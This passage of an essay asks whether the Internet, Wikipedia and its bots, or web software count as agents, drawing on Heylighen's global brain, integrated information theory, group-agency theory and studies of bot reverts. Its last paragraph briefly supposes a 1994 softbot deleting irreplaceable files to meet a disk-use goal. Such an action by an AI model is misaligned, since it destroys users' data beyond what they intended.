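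The networks' defences have improved since 2008, when RIPE NCC's members were still discussing digital certificates for addresses. Operators can now publish signed records of who may announce a block of addresses. The security company Curator found 38.2 per cent fewer networks responsible for hijacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (CNews, *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов*, 2026). The number responsible for leaks fell by only 6.4 per cent, because the records don't cover leaks. They also didn't stop the Softaculous attack, because the false route passed the check. A newer kind of record, which lists a network's authorised providers, should help with leaks, but only 556 autonomous systems, about 0.5 per cent, had published one at the start of 2026, according to a report to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators.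 This is adaptation in the stronger sense, in which the rules change, but its pace depends on how quickly separate operators decide to take part.

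## The global brain hypothesis, which treats the whole Internet as one agent

According to the global brain hypothesis, people and the networks that connect them form a single information-processing system, much as brain cells make up the brain of one animal. Brain cells respond mostly to other cells, and none of them is in charge. Network operators could likewise be parts of one system, even though they look like a collection of agents because each decides independently when to adopt a new safeguard.

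The idea is older than the Internet. In lectures and essays from 1936 to 1938, the novelist H. G. Wells called for a "World Brain", a permanent encyclopaedia with contributions from universities everywhere and a standing editorial organisation to keep it up to date. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) described humanity and its machines as one organism, with people as its cells. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, sorts writers into three groups: those who imagine a universal knowledge system, as Wells did, those who see a social organism, as Stock did, and those who see an emergent level of consciousness.

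Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has tried to replace the metaphor with a model. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017) treats the network that connects people and technology as the nervous system of a "social superorganism", an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. In a definition quoted on organism.earth, he includes everybody on the planet in this network. The agent in his theory is therefore global society, and the Internet serves as its nerves. Since a nervous system is only part of an organism, the Internet without its users is only part of an agent, even if Heylighen is right.

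### Traces that prompt the next action

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen makes stigmergy the main mechanism of the global brain. In stigmergy, a trace that one participant leaves in shared surroundings prompts the next participant's action. For example, an animal that pushes through tall grass leaves a faint trail. Other animals take this easier route and flatten the grass further, until there is a clear path that helps them all, although none meant to cooperate or needed to know that the others existed.

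He distinguishes two kinds of stigmergy. Quantitative stigmergy strengthens an existing option, as when ants add scent to a trail that leads to food. Qualitative stigmergy creates new options, as when a wasp adds a cell to a nest and changes where the next wasp can build. His example of the qualitative kind on the Web is Wikipedia, where each editor works on the text that earlier editors left.

Search ranking is his example of the quantitative kind. A reader who finds a useful page after a long search may link to it from their own page, which saves others the trouble. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In a simplified version, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and all the scores add up to 1. Suppose that page A links to B and C, page B links to C, and page C links to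 A. The scores a, b and c must then satisfy

a = c, b = a/2 and c = a/2 + b.

Now suppose that the author of page C adds a link to B:

| Page | Score before the new link | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.44 |

One person's link has moved page B ahead of page A. A search engine that used these scores would show B to more people, and some of them might link to it too.

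In the brain, neurons that fire in quick succession become more strongly connected. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) proposes the same rule for the Web. The link between two pages would strengthen whenever someone read one soon after the other, and weaken if hardly anyone did. A program could then start from several ideas and follow the strongest links. When Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen gave their prototype the words "building", "work" and "paper", it returned "office".

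A well-worn trail may not be the best route. Heylighen himself notes that people choosing between equally good options tend to pick the one they encounter most often, so an early lead can become permanent. This could happen with search results as easily as with video formats.

The comparison with ants also leaves out the search engine's owner. If shops began paying for links, a high score would no longer indicate a useful page, but the formula would keep rewarding links until the company's engineers changed it. As with congestion control, the part that adapts when its actions start to have different effects includes particular people.

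### From shared problem-solving to a superorganism

As a network of trails improves, each animal does less to maintain it, while the trails do more to determine where each animal goes. Heylighen says that it eventually becomes simpler to describe the trails as directing the animals. In his terms, the medium has become a mediator. His route from there to a superorganism seems to go like this:

1. Agents that leave traces in a shared medium can solve problems that none of them could solve alone.
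2. The medium improves with use, until it coordinates what they do.
3. On the Web, the process works by strengthening connections and following them outward, as a brain does.
4. People and their artefacts also produce one another, which makes global society a living system, and any living system has the overall goal of maintaining itself.
5. The Web is therefore becoming the brain of a living system with a goal of its own.

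The first two steps are also consistent with the Internet being an environment, because a path through a field can coordinate animals without being an agent. The third step is about mechanism, and similar mechanisms can serve different ends. A dog's brain learns things that help the dog, whereas better links help a reader who is trying to repair a bicycle. The case for treating the Internet as one agent therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

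Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded a discussion group on the global brain with Heylighen in 1996, described agents as existing inside the network. In his account, machines and cables form a fairly stable base on which data moves and programs run, and agents exist within this activity. They may be human or artificial, and they help with computations spread over many machines and interact mainly with one another. A software agent of this kind isn't located on any one machine and would not exist if the data stopped flowing. Goertzel expected, for instance, that a website might take a customer's money and hand all the work to agents representing other machines.

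In this picture, the Internet is an environment with inhabitants. Goertzel still thought their interactions could make the whole network intelligent, and he found this more interesting than the intelligence of any single agent. But he described the whole as social, made up of many points of view, which sounds more like a community than a single agent. He thought the human brain was social in the same sense, so he wouldn't have taken this as a reason to deny the network a mind.

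### Are people inside the boundary?

Heylighen counts people as part of the system, along with their buildings, roads, computers and books. He relies on autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and thereby separates itself from its surroundings. Society produces its components when people use tools to raise more people and make more tools. A single country imports people, goods and knowledge, so Heylighen concludes that only global society is properly self-producing.

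Maturana and Varela restricted autopoiesis to biological organisms, and their definition requires a system to make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Heylighen answers that a hermit crab lives in a shell it didn't make, and that global society likewise has boundaries it didn't make, the atmosphere above and the rock below. He adds that police, courts and armies serve as a kind of immune system for society, acting against invaders and internal "renegades" such as criminals and computer viruses.

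These are good replies. If global society does maintain itself and deal with intruders, it comes closer than a thermostat to the self-maintained boundary that Barandiaran and colleagues require. Heylighen decides what is inside a system by what the system controls, not by location, so for the immune system a tumour counts as a disturbance just as a germ does. But to apply this test to society, we must already know society's goal. A smuggler is a renegade if the goal is to enforce the law, but a useful part of the distribution system if the goal is to meet demand.

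With a boundary this wide, the message from Oslo to Lima becomes an internal event, as does the diversion of YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The system sends mostly waste and heat across the boundary. It easily meets the condition that it originate its own actions, since everybody who acts is inside it, but very little of what people ordinarily call the Internet's behaviour still counts as behaviour of the whole system.

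### What goal belongs to the whole?

Heylighen thinks a system can have a goal without a central controller. *Complexity and Philosophy*, which he wrote with Cilliers and Gershenson, explains goal-directed action as negative feedback, in which a system counteracts whatever pushes it away from a preferred state. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen applies this to markets. A shortage raises the price, so producers make more and the shortage shrinks, although nobody is in charge.

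He takes from William Powers's theory of control the point that effective feedback amplifies, so that a small deviation produces a large correction. Suppose that a disturbance would cause a shortage of d if nobody reacted, and that producers supply G extra units for each unit still missing. The remaining shortage e then satisfies e = d − Ge, which gives

e = d/(1 + G).

If frost destroys 10 tonnes of coffee and G is 1, then 5 tonnes are still missing after growers elsewhere respond. If G is 9, only 1 tonne is missing.

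This explains how a market can regulate something without a regulator, but the target comes from the people who want coffee. Heylighen says the superorganism's goals emerge from the public's "aggregate demand", and adding up what members want doesn't yet give the whole a goal of its own.

That may not matter on the weaker standard for a collective agent, since Jørgensen and colleagues' median-voting countries did well on it with goals that came from their citizens. But their test requires interventions, and Heylighen concedes that we can only observe global society, not experiment on it. Goertzel saw a related difficulty in measuring the network. Recording the state of every machine at one moment would require synchronising them all, and the Internet depends on their working without synchronisation.

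Even writers who like the idea question whether the whole system has a settled goal yet. *Information-energy metasystem model* accepts that a global superorganism is developing but describes present control systems as inadequate for aligning a stable global goal. A 1995 paper described in *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* concluded that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to further integration.

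### Survival as the goal

Survival is a better candidate. Heylighen holds that an organism's particular goals all serve the overall goal of maintaining its organisation, and that fitness is the implicit goal of every system that natural selection creates. This goal could at least belong to the whole, because global society could outlive everyone now in it, and some people could survive its collapse.

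The appeal to natural selection is the weak part of this argument. Animals behave as if they aimed at survival because their ancestors left more descendants than their competitors did. There is only one global society, and it has no competitors or descendants. Heylighen compares Britain's former colonies to the shoots of a plant, but the only offspring he can imagine for global society are on other planets.

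He also has a broader notion of selection that doesn't need a population. Following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, he argues that any system whose changes are not completely reversible leaves unstable states and tends towards stable, "fitter" ones. But a ball that settles in a valley does this too, so by this standard nearly everything would have survival as its goal.

Demand and survival can also conflict. Heylighen acknowledges that markets disregard harms such as pollution, and says that only "an outside system (the government)" can steer them. But the boundary he draws around the global brain includes governments. One part of an animal often restrains another, as a full stomach reduces appetite, and a defender could say that governments restrain markets in the same way. But there are about 200 governments, each with its own aims, so the question of who has the goal comes up again.

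To distinguish a goal of survival held by global society as a whole from the aims of its members, we need a case where the two conflict. Suppose that long-distance trade began to endanger global society by exposing every continent to the same crop diseases, while every trader and country still gained from its own trade. If the whole had survival as a goal and could act on it, trade should fall. If trade fell only once some traders or governments expected to lose by it, their aims would explain the change without a further goal for the whole.

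Heylighen himself explains why countries remain in the global system by referring to the countries' aims. A country that left would lose goods, knowledge and new technology, and would fall behind until its government changed its policy. Gao and Rexford similarly explain stable routing by referring to the aims of individual networks.

Heylighen's most careful reply is that it may not matter whether society is strictly an organism. He adopts what Brian Gaines called the "collective stance", viewing a collective as if it were an individual when this helps to make sense of events. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it should likewise be judged by whether it improves predictions. Heylighen accepts that a weaker theory of social evolution could probably explain most of the trends he describes, but says that the superorganism model yields more specific predictions, including an immune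 system for computers, a fully automatic distribution network, and a Web that learns new links by itself.

In 2007, Heylighen expected most of these developments within 10 to 20 years. That period is nearly over, and the results are mixed. Automated security software and recommendations that learn from use are now ordinary, but people still handle goods at many stages. Even if every prediction came true, that would be weak evidence for a global brain, because firms sell security software to customers who want it, whether or not those customers are parts of a larger agent. So Heylighen answers the objection about the boundary fairly well, but not the objection about the goal.

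### Could the Internet be conscious?

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there presumably is for a rabbit but not for a bowl of soup. Consciousness differs from agency, although discussions of a global brain often conflate the two.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch has entertained the idea that the Internet might become conscious, according to Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*. In an interview that Horgan published as *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest to Crack Consciousness*, Koch listed the Internet alongside newborn babies, bees and iPhones as cases that a science of consciousness needs to address. He favours integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed to compute how conscious a system is from how far it integrates information. The theory doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. According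 to The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, experience might extend to physical systems that did not evolve.

The theory also has an exclusion rule, which *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) describes and criticises. When one integrated system contains another, only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. Suppose each person integrates 100 units of information and a network that includes them integrates 60. The people are conscious and the network isn't. If the network reached 101, it would become conscious and the people would stop being conscious. So if the theory is right, anyone who is sure of being conscious can conclude that no larger system they are part of is conscious, including a global brain. The rule still allows for a conscious network made only of machines.

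Schwitzgebel finds the rule hard to believe. A large enough election, suitably organised, could integrate more information than any voter's brain. Under the rule, one more postal ballot could then end every voter's consciousness, even though they would all behave as before.

His own argument supports the opposite conclusion. He addresses it to materialists, who think that people are conscious because their matter is organised in the right way. They should probably accept that an alien could be conscious if it behaved as intelligently as we do, whatever it was made of. Schwitzgebel imagines sea creatures whose thinking is spread across a thousand detachable limbs linked by light signals, and mammoth-like visitors with ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. If these are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and those parts can be animals. It also doesn't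 have to be clever, since rabbits are conscious. The United States, taken as a thing with people among its parts, then seems to qualify as conscious. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, mentions that it represents its surroundings and reports on its own condition.

Schwitzgebel left open whether to accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a relevant difference, or become more sceptical of this kind of metaphysics. Hilary Putnam's earlier rule that nothing capable of feeling pain can consist of parts that separately feel pain would provide such a difference. Schwitzgebel replied that Putnam gave no reason for the rule except wanting to exclude swarms of bees. He also repeated Ned Block's objection that if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, the rule would imply that you were unconscious even though you behaved exactly as before.

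The argument applies less easily to the Internet because the Internet, unlike the United States, has no officials who speak in its name. Even a conscious Internet might not be an agent. Integrated information theory measures how integrated a system is, not whether it has goals. Schwitzgebel notes that Tononi allows a photodiode, a simple light detector, to have a tiny amount of consciousness, but a photodiode doesn't adapt its actions to reach a goal. *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2016) can't establish agency either, because it assumes much of it by listing sophisticated goal-directedness among the criteria that the country already meets. Conversely, a firm could count as an agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' test even if it had no experiences.

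### Agents that take shape while they interact

Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) argue in *Cognitive Development of the Web* that agents form through interaction. The boundary between an individual and its surroundings emerges during this process, and the two continue to shape each other. Veitas and Weinbaum therefore think that starting from a boundary and then examining what lies inside it, as in all the arguments above, is the wrong order. They propose studying the individual and its environment as a pair, which they call the "individual-milieu dyad".

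One of their examples is an orchid in Madagascar and the sphinx moth that evolved with it. Each is part of the environment the other adapted to, so a biologist who studied only one would miss the reason for its shape. A search engine and its users may be similar. People learn which words produce good results, and the engine's ranking changes with which results they choose, so each partly shapes the other.

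Veitas and Weinbaum also point out that, for any agent, all other agents are part of the environment. On this view, "agent" and "environment" are roles in an interaction, so asking which one the Internet is makes no more sense than asking whether a person is a buyer or a seller.

This is a helpful correction to the picture of fixed boundaries, especially for software that changes with use, but it leaves open the question about goals. Under Veitas and Weinbaum's own definition, a cognitive agent must select relevant events and suitable actions, following a goal or a standard of fitness. If we study a search engine together with its users, we can still ask whether the pair selects anything or only the company and the users do. Veitas and Weinbaum also still call people and their technology together a "super-organism", so they haven't entirely given up the idea of one large individual.

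## Wikipedia and its bots as a group that may act

The Internet as a whole may have no goal of its own, but a smaller group that works online might. Wikipedia, the volunteer-written online encyclopedia, is a good candidate. Its editors have policies, standing committees and procedures for settling disputes. They carry out much of what they decide with bots, which are programs that edit pages without a person directing each step. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that bots made about 15 per cent of the edits to all of Wikipedia's language editions in 2014.

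### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a theory of group agents in *Group Agency* (2011). *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises List's later definition of an agent. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. In a shipping company, the cargo lists might be representational states and the business plan a motivational state, while the staff do the acting.

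A crowd waiting for a train has no such states beyond those of the people in it, because it has no decision procedure. Fourie cites Virginia Held, who argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, unlike a random collection of people. Peter French similarly held that a corporation's chain of command and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation.

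Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He held that only people literally have intentions, because only people have conscious minds. A corporation has them "as if", either by analogy or because somebody, such as a court, has declared that it should be treated as having them. List, by contrast, thinks group agents are real, because social scientists couldn't make sense of how firms, courts and states behave without describing them as pursuing goals. This is close to Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance be necessary for good prediction. Agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness, so Velasquez's objection succeeds only if the members' own views explain everything the group does.

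### Three editors and one article

Suppose that three editors have to decide whether Wikipedia should keep an article about a small museum. They agree that it should stay if, and only if, its sources are independent of the museum and the coverage in them is substantial. They disagree about whether the article meets these conditions:

| | Are the sources independent? | Is the coverage substantial? | Should the article stay? |
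|---|---|---|---|
| First editor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second editor | Yes | No | No |
| Third editor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition has the support of two of the three editors, but two of the three reject the conclusion that follows from the conditions. The majority answers are therefore inconsistent, although each editor's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

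Changing the number of votes required doesn't help. Take any rule that looks only at how many of the three accept a statement, treats all statements alike, and always accepts either a statement or its denial but never both. Two editors accept "the sources are independent", two accept "the coverage is substantial", and two accept "the conditions don't both hold". One editor accepts the opposite of each. The rule must therefore work in one of two ways:

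- If two votes are enough and one is not, the group accepts each condition and denies that both hold.
- If one vote is enough and two are not (an odd rule, but the proof has to cover it), the group denies each condition and affirms that both hold.

The group contradicts itself either way. List and Pettit proved a general version of this result in 2002.

The editors can avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of the rule's features. They could vote only on the two conditions and let the answer follow, but then the article stays even though two of the three think it should go. They could vote only on the outcome, but then they remove the article without an agreed reason. Or they could keep talking until somebody changes their mind. As with the simulated countries that voted on pollution, the result depends on the procedure as well as the members' preferences.

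If the editors vote only on the conditions, the group ends up with a position that most of them reject. This is probably the best reply to Velasquez. He could answer that the decision still originates with the editors, who accepted the rule and cast the votes. It does, but someone who knew only how many editors wanted to keep the article would predict the wrong outcome.

The problem gets harder over time. If one set of editors decides in March whether the sources are independent, another decides in April whether the coverage is sufficient, and a third votes on the article in May, their decisions may contradict each other even if each is sensible. To hold a consistent view, a group needs some way to notice such contradictions and to let earlier decisions limit later ones.

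### Consensus, arbitration and the approval of bots

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how Wikipedia's editors settle disagreements. Their basic method is consensus, supported by formal policies. A widely cited essay on the English Wikipedia advises editors to make changes boldly, revert (undo) changes they find unacceptable, and then discuss them. If two editors can't agree, the discussion moves to forums with more participants. The most difficult disputes can reach the Arbitration Committee, which Geiger and Halfaker compare to a supreme court.

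Bots face a stricter procedure. On the English Wikipedia, a bot may not edit articles until a standing committee, the Bot Approvals Group, has approved it for a specific task. Its operator must respond to complaints, and the committee can withdraw its approval if the operator doesn't. Any administrator can also block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.

In February 2013, Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, asked the committee to approve a new task for his program Addbot. Each article then contained a hidden list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages. A new central database called Wikidata had made these lists redundant, and Shoreland proposed to remove them wherever Wikidata already held the links. The committee agreed within two days. Over 20 days in March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia.

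The episode fits List's definition rather well. Wikidata represented which articles had links, the approved proposal stated what the editors wanted done with them, and Addbot changed the pages accordingly. Shoreland contributed the idea and the program, but he could not have run the program on his own authority.

A dispute about another program, Mathbot, comes closer to the discursive dilemma. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics, and some of its links went to redirects, which forward the reader to another title, or to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a word. The mathematics editors found these links useful, but English Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged them, so other bots replaced them and Mathbot put them back. Both practices had supporters, and the same page could not follow both.

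An editor raised the problem with Mathbot's developer, who wanted an exception for the lists. The argument moved to a page for mathematics editors and then to a more widely advertised discussion with a straw poll. After two months and 17,500 words, the participants agreed that the lists in the encyclopedia would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors elsewhere on the site. They had found and removed a contradiction in what Wikipedia was doing, as a group with a consistent view must be able to do.

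These cases support calling Wikipedia a group agent, with two reservations. First, each large language edition appoints its own administrators and sets its own policy on bots, and Shoreland had to seek approval from many editions. The English edition's community is therefore a better candidate than all the editions together. Second, most edits don't carry out a collective decision. Somebody who corrects a date works alone on what other editors have written, which is the kind of cooperation through traces that Heylighen calls stigmergy. Wikipedia's editors may form a group agent when they use their procedures and a collection of agents the rest of the time.

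### Can Wikipedia testify?

In 2009, the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen asked whether Wikipedia itself can be a source of testimony and, if so, how readers could judge whether to trust such an unusual source. She regarded group testimony as a paradigm case of collective epistemic agency, the capacity of a group to know things and inform others, so her question concerns whether Wikipedia is an agent as well as whether it is accurate.

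There is some reason to think that Wikipedia gives testimony as a group. Hundreds of people may have worked on an article, and perhaps none of them would vouch for every sentence. If the article as a whole is testimony, it is hard to name an individual who gives it. Readers similarly attribute a company's annual report to the company, even if they know that several departments wrote it.

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that believing what someone tells us depends on our opinion of that person's honesty and ability to know the truth. Goodwin points out in *The Authority of Wikipedia* that on accounts like this nobody should ever believe Wikipedia, since readers can't assess what its anonymous contributors know. She suggests that readers can instead trust it because its contributors are visibly passionate about the project. But the difficulty of assessing contributors concerns only whether to believe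 the testimony, since a stranger on a train can testify about the next station even if we have no idea how reliable the stranger is.

A more serious problem is that often nobody has asserted the text on Wikipedia's behalf. A company's board approves its annual report before publication, but a Wikipedia article is whatever the last person to edit it left there. If a vandal changed the museum's founding date a minute ago, readers see the vandal's date under Wikipedia's name, although the group has not produced or accepted it through any procedure. Editors can plausibly be said to accept what they leave in place in an article that many of them watch, but not in one that hardly anybody reads. So the case that Wikipedia testifies is fairly good for passages that editors have argued over and settled, and weak for most of the rest.

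### Why the whole Internet has no such procedure

The Internet's operators have no committee that can approve a task for the whole network and no forum that can resolve a dispute between any two of them. For example, nobody is responsible for reconciling the operators' preferences in the ring of three networks that never settle on their routes. By contrast, Wikipedia's mathematics editors and the guideline's defenders had to find a common solution because they were writing the same encyclopedia under rules both groups accepted.

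The standards bodies come closer. The IETF has a stated mission and working groups, and it decides by "rough consensus", so it may well be a group agent in its own right. It can form a view about how routers should behave and publish it as a protocol, but it can't make operators adopt it, whereas a bot can rename a category on every Wikipedia page once the editors decide to. The IETF is therefore better described as an agent that influences the Internet than as the means by which the Internet makes decisions.

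### Bots that undo one another's edits

Tsvetkova and colleagues reported that Wikipedia's bots often undid each other's edits, whereas we might expect them to work together if a community of editors is one agent. They studied 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years, from 2001 to 2010. According to their 2016 preprint, they started with 6,627 accounts whose names or official status suggested a bot. After checking the accounts' user pages, they had a list of 1,549 bots, each linked to its owner.

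They measured disagreement by counting reverts. For each version of an article, they computed a hash, a short code that in practice matches another version's only if the whole text is the same. If the fifth version has the same hash as the third, the fifth edit restored the earlier text, and its author reverted the author of the fourth.

| English Wikipedia, 2001–2010 | Bots reverting bots | Humans reverting humans |
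|---|---|---|
| Average number of reverts per editor | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs in which each reverted the other at least once | 46% | 9% |

The average of 105 reverts is high partly because bots make far more edits than people do. As a share of their edits, bots reverted one another much less often than humans did, as Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge. The bots differed from humans in that their reverts went in both directions and continued over a long time, typically with about a month between successive reverts.

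To describe these exchanges, the investigators gave each pair of editors a running score that rises by 1 when the first reverts the second and falls by 1 when the second reverts the first. If the two make r₁ and r₂ reverts in total, then

imbalance = |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂) and

reciprocity = (number of times the score changes direction) / (r₁ + r₂ − 1).

If two bots take turns and make six reverts in all, imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 1, and these values are reversed if one bot makes all six. A program used these two measures and the speed of the exchange to sort the pairs with more than five reverts into four types. On the English Wikipedia, 52 per cent of bot pairs fell into the two more balanced types, compared with 42 per cent of human pairs. According to the preprint, the data didn't cluster well by one statistical check. The investigators used the types only to compare bots with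 people.

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple bots designed to help could end up in "continuous disagreement". They thought this probably happened because people create and run bots individually, without a formal way of coordinating with other owners. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, the same links that Addbot later removed. They therefore believed that the conflict had ended after Wikidata took over that work in 2013.

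### The same kind of edits as maintenance

These findings surprised Geiger and Halfaker, who had both contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years. The dataset released with the first study lacked details they needed, so they built their own. It covers seven of the first study's language editions from 2001 to 2016 and contains 924,945 cases in which one bot reverted another, 561,936 of them in articles.

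They doubted that most of these were fights, for two reasons. Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the edit they undid, and on the English Wikipedia the median was 138 days. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page.

The first study found that bots often reverted each other in both directions. This seems to contradict that finding because the two studies counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted them for each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker counted them for each pair on each page. If one bot reverts a second in the article on Estonia and the second reverts the first a month later in the article on Niels Bohr, the first method records reverts in both directions, while the second records two unanswered reverts.

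They then examined individual cases. One of them involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which the first study's authors had mentioned in interviews as an example of conflict. The page concerned was titled "Japan-United States relations", with a hyphen, and it only forwarded readers to the main article:

1. In July 2008, an editor renamed the main article so that its title had a long dash. The old page forwarded readers to the new title.
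2. In February 2009, another editor added spaces around the dash. The old page now led to a page that led to the article, which Wikipedians call a double redirect. Within five hours, Xqbot made the old page point directly to the article.
3. Later in 2009, a third editor removed the spaces. This created another double redirect, and DarknessBot fixed it.

DarknessBot's correction restored the exact text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counts as a revert. But both bots ran the same code for the same purpose and did not disagree. At most, the people who renamed the article disagreed, and they may just have been following a style guide that had changed.

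To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker classified reverts using edit summaries, the short notes that accompany edits. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for different kinds of work and checked random samples of what each pattern found. On the English Wikipedia, 45 per cent of the reverts in articles fixed double redirects and 49 per cent maintained links between languages. They classified 1.39 per cent as fights and could not classify 1.07 per cent. Across the seven editions, their most cautious estimate was that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were conflicts. The figure fell to about 0.5 per cent when they counted only suspicious cases in which the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page within 180 days.

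The real fights they found usually resulted from somebody's mistake or oversight. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of each reference. AnomieBOT repaired the references and CyberBot II damaged them again, 396 times across 15 pages. The two developers agreed about what their bots should do, and CyberBot II's developer fixed the bug soon after other editors reported it. Another fight, between Mathbot and FrescoBot over how to write a link, lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 before anybody noticed.

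### Which reading does the evidence support?

Earlier researchers found that reverts predicted disputes between human editors fairly well. *Dynamics of Disagreement* argues that a revert need not have a social motive, but that consistent patterns of reverts can indicate hostility. Geiger and Halfaker's cases show that reverts are not a reliable sign of conflict between bots, because two bots with the same aim can produce the same pattern whenever people change their minds about a page's title.

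Their own method is also limited because an edit summary records what a developer programmed the bot to write. CyberBot II, for example, described its edits as rescuing sources while it was deleting them. Their percentages also cover the years up to 2016, including the orderly mass removal of links in 2013, after the first study's period. On the English Wikipedia, the median time before a revert was 26 days in 2008, compared with 299 in 2016, so the earlier years may have contained a larger share of conflict. Still, both studies found that bots maintaining links between languages accounted for much of the activity, and there is a strong case that those bots were mostly doing routine work.

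An experiment could distinguish conflict from routine maintenance. If people stopped renaming articles, Xqbot and DarknessBot would have nothing left to fix and their reverts would stop, but Mathbot and FrescoBot would have gone on indefinitely because each responded to the other's edits. If an administrator instead blocked one bot of each pair, the mathematics lists would differ depending on which bot was left, as expected in a conflict. Another bot with the same code would fix the double redirect in the same way, since it matters little which bot does routine maintenance.

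In some cases, whether something counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. Geiger and Halfaker argue that a bot and its developer should be studied as a single unit, because the developer has to defend the bot in discussions, respond to complaints and repair the code. Kenton and colleagues likewise consider the thermostat and its designers together.

| Case | Each bot is an agent | Each bot and its developer are an agent | The editing community is an agent |
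|---|---|---|---|
| Xqbot and DarknessBot | One undoes the other's work | Two agents with the same aim do the same job | Routine maintenance after a change of title |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT | A fight over references | Two agents agree, but one has a faulty tool | An internal fault that the community finds and repairs |
| Mathbot and the bots that fix redirects | A fight over links | A real disagreement about what the lists are for | An inconsistency that the community resolves by discussion |

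The first column describes what the programs did to the pages, but it can't explain why the fights stopped, because none of the bots changed its own rule. The second column explains how CyberBot II's bug was fixed. The third is most useful for the dispute over Mathbot, which was resolved through a discussion that neither side controlled. Wikipedia's editors had already identified and resolved every bot fight that Geiger and Halfaker found. This supports the view that the community corrects itself, although the correction took two and a half years in the case of Mathbot and FrescoBot.

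## The Web as an environment for software agents

Wikipedia's bots edit the pages of one community, which can approve the bots or switch them off. Most other programs on the Web visit sites with many owners, and no common committee governs what they do there. *Architecture of the World Wide Web, Volume One* (2004), published by the Web standards consortium W3C, calls the Web an "information space" and defines Web agents as people or software acting on it.

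### Browsers as agents

In the W3C document's example, a traveller named Nadia finds a web address for Oaxaca's weather in a magazine and types it into her browser. The browser requests the page from the server at that address, then requests the weather maps the page refers to. The document calls the browser a "user agent" because it acts on behalf of a user. Its other examples of software agents include servers, media players and the spiders that collect pages for search engines.

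A browser hardly originates its own actions, though. It fetches the maps because of its configuration and the page's instructions, and it would do the same if Nadia had left the room. W3C's "user agent" is an agent in the sense that a travel agent is one, because it acts for somebody else. A stray dog is an agent in the other sense, since it originates its actions but represents nobody.

W3C's August 2004 draft described all software agents as acting "on behalf of a person, entity, or process". The final version, published that December, applies that description only to user agents, so a program can count as a Web agent without acting on anyone's behalf. Under that version, the server that sends Nadia her page is an agent, and it is also part of the environment that her browser acts on.

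### The softbot

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described the Internet Softbot, a software robot meant to do more than a browser. It used commands as a physical robot uses arms and cameras. It acted by copying files and sending mail, and it sensed its surroundings through lookup services such as netfind, which searched for people's e-mail addresses. When a user stated a goal, the softbot searched for a sequence of commands to achieve it.

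If the goal was to find the e-mail address of the researcher David McAllester, netfind required the name of his institution, so the softbot first searched bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, took the name from it, and gave that to netfind. If a service was down, the softbot tried another way.

A request to send the budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU" was harder. The softbot might know of only one Mitchell at the university, but it could not conclude that there were no others, so it ran a command that listed them all and, if necessary, asked the user to choose. If the user had left out the university, the softbot would have estimated how much work it would take to search the whole Internet for Mitchells and asked for more information.

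The softbot came much closer than a browser to choosing actions to reach a goal, but it relied on its developers' descriptions of what each command required and did. If netfind had begun returning the wrong addresses, the softbot would presumably have kept using it until somebody corrected the description. As with Wikipedia's bots, the program and its developers together could adapt to more changes than the program alone.

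Etzioni and Weld also worried about what the softbot might do to its environment. If asked to reduce disk use below 90 per cent, it might do so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes and leave things as close as possible to how it found them, but they had not yet implemented these ideas.

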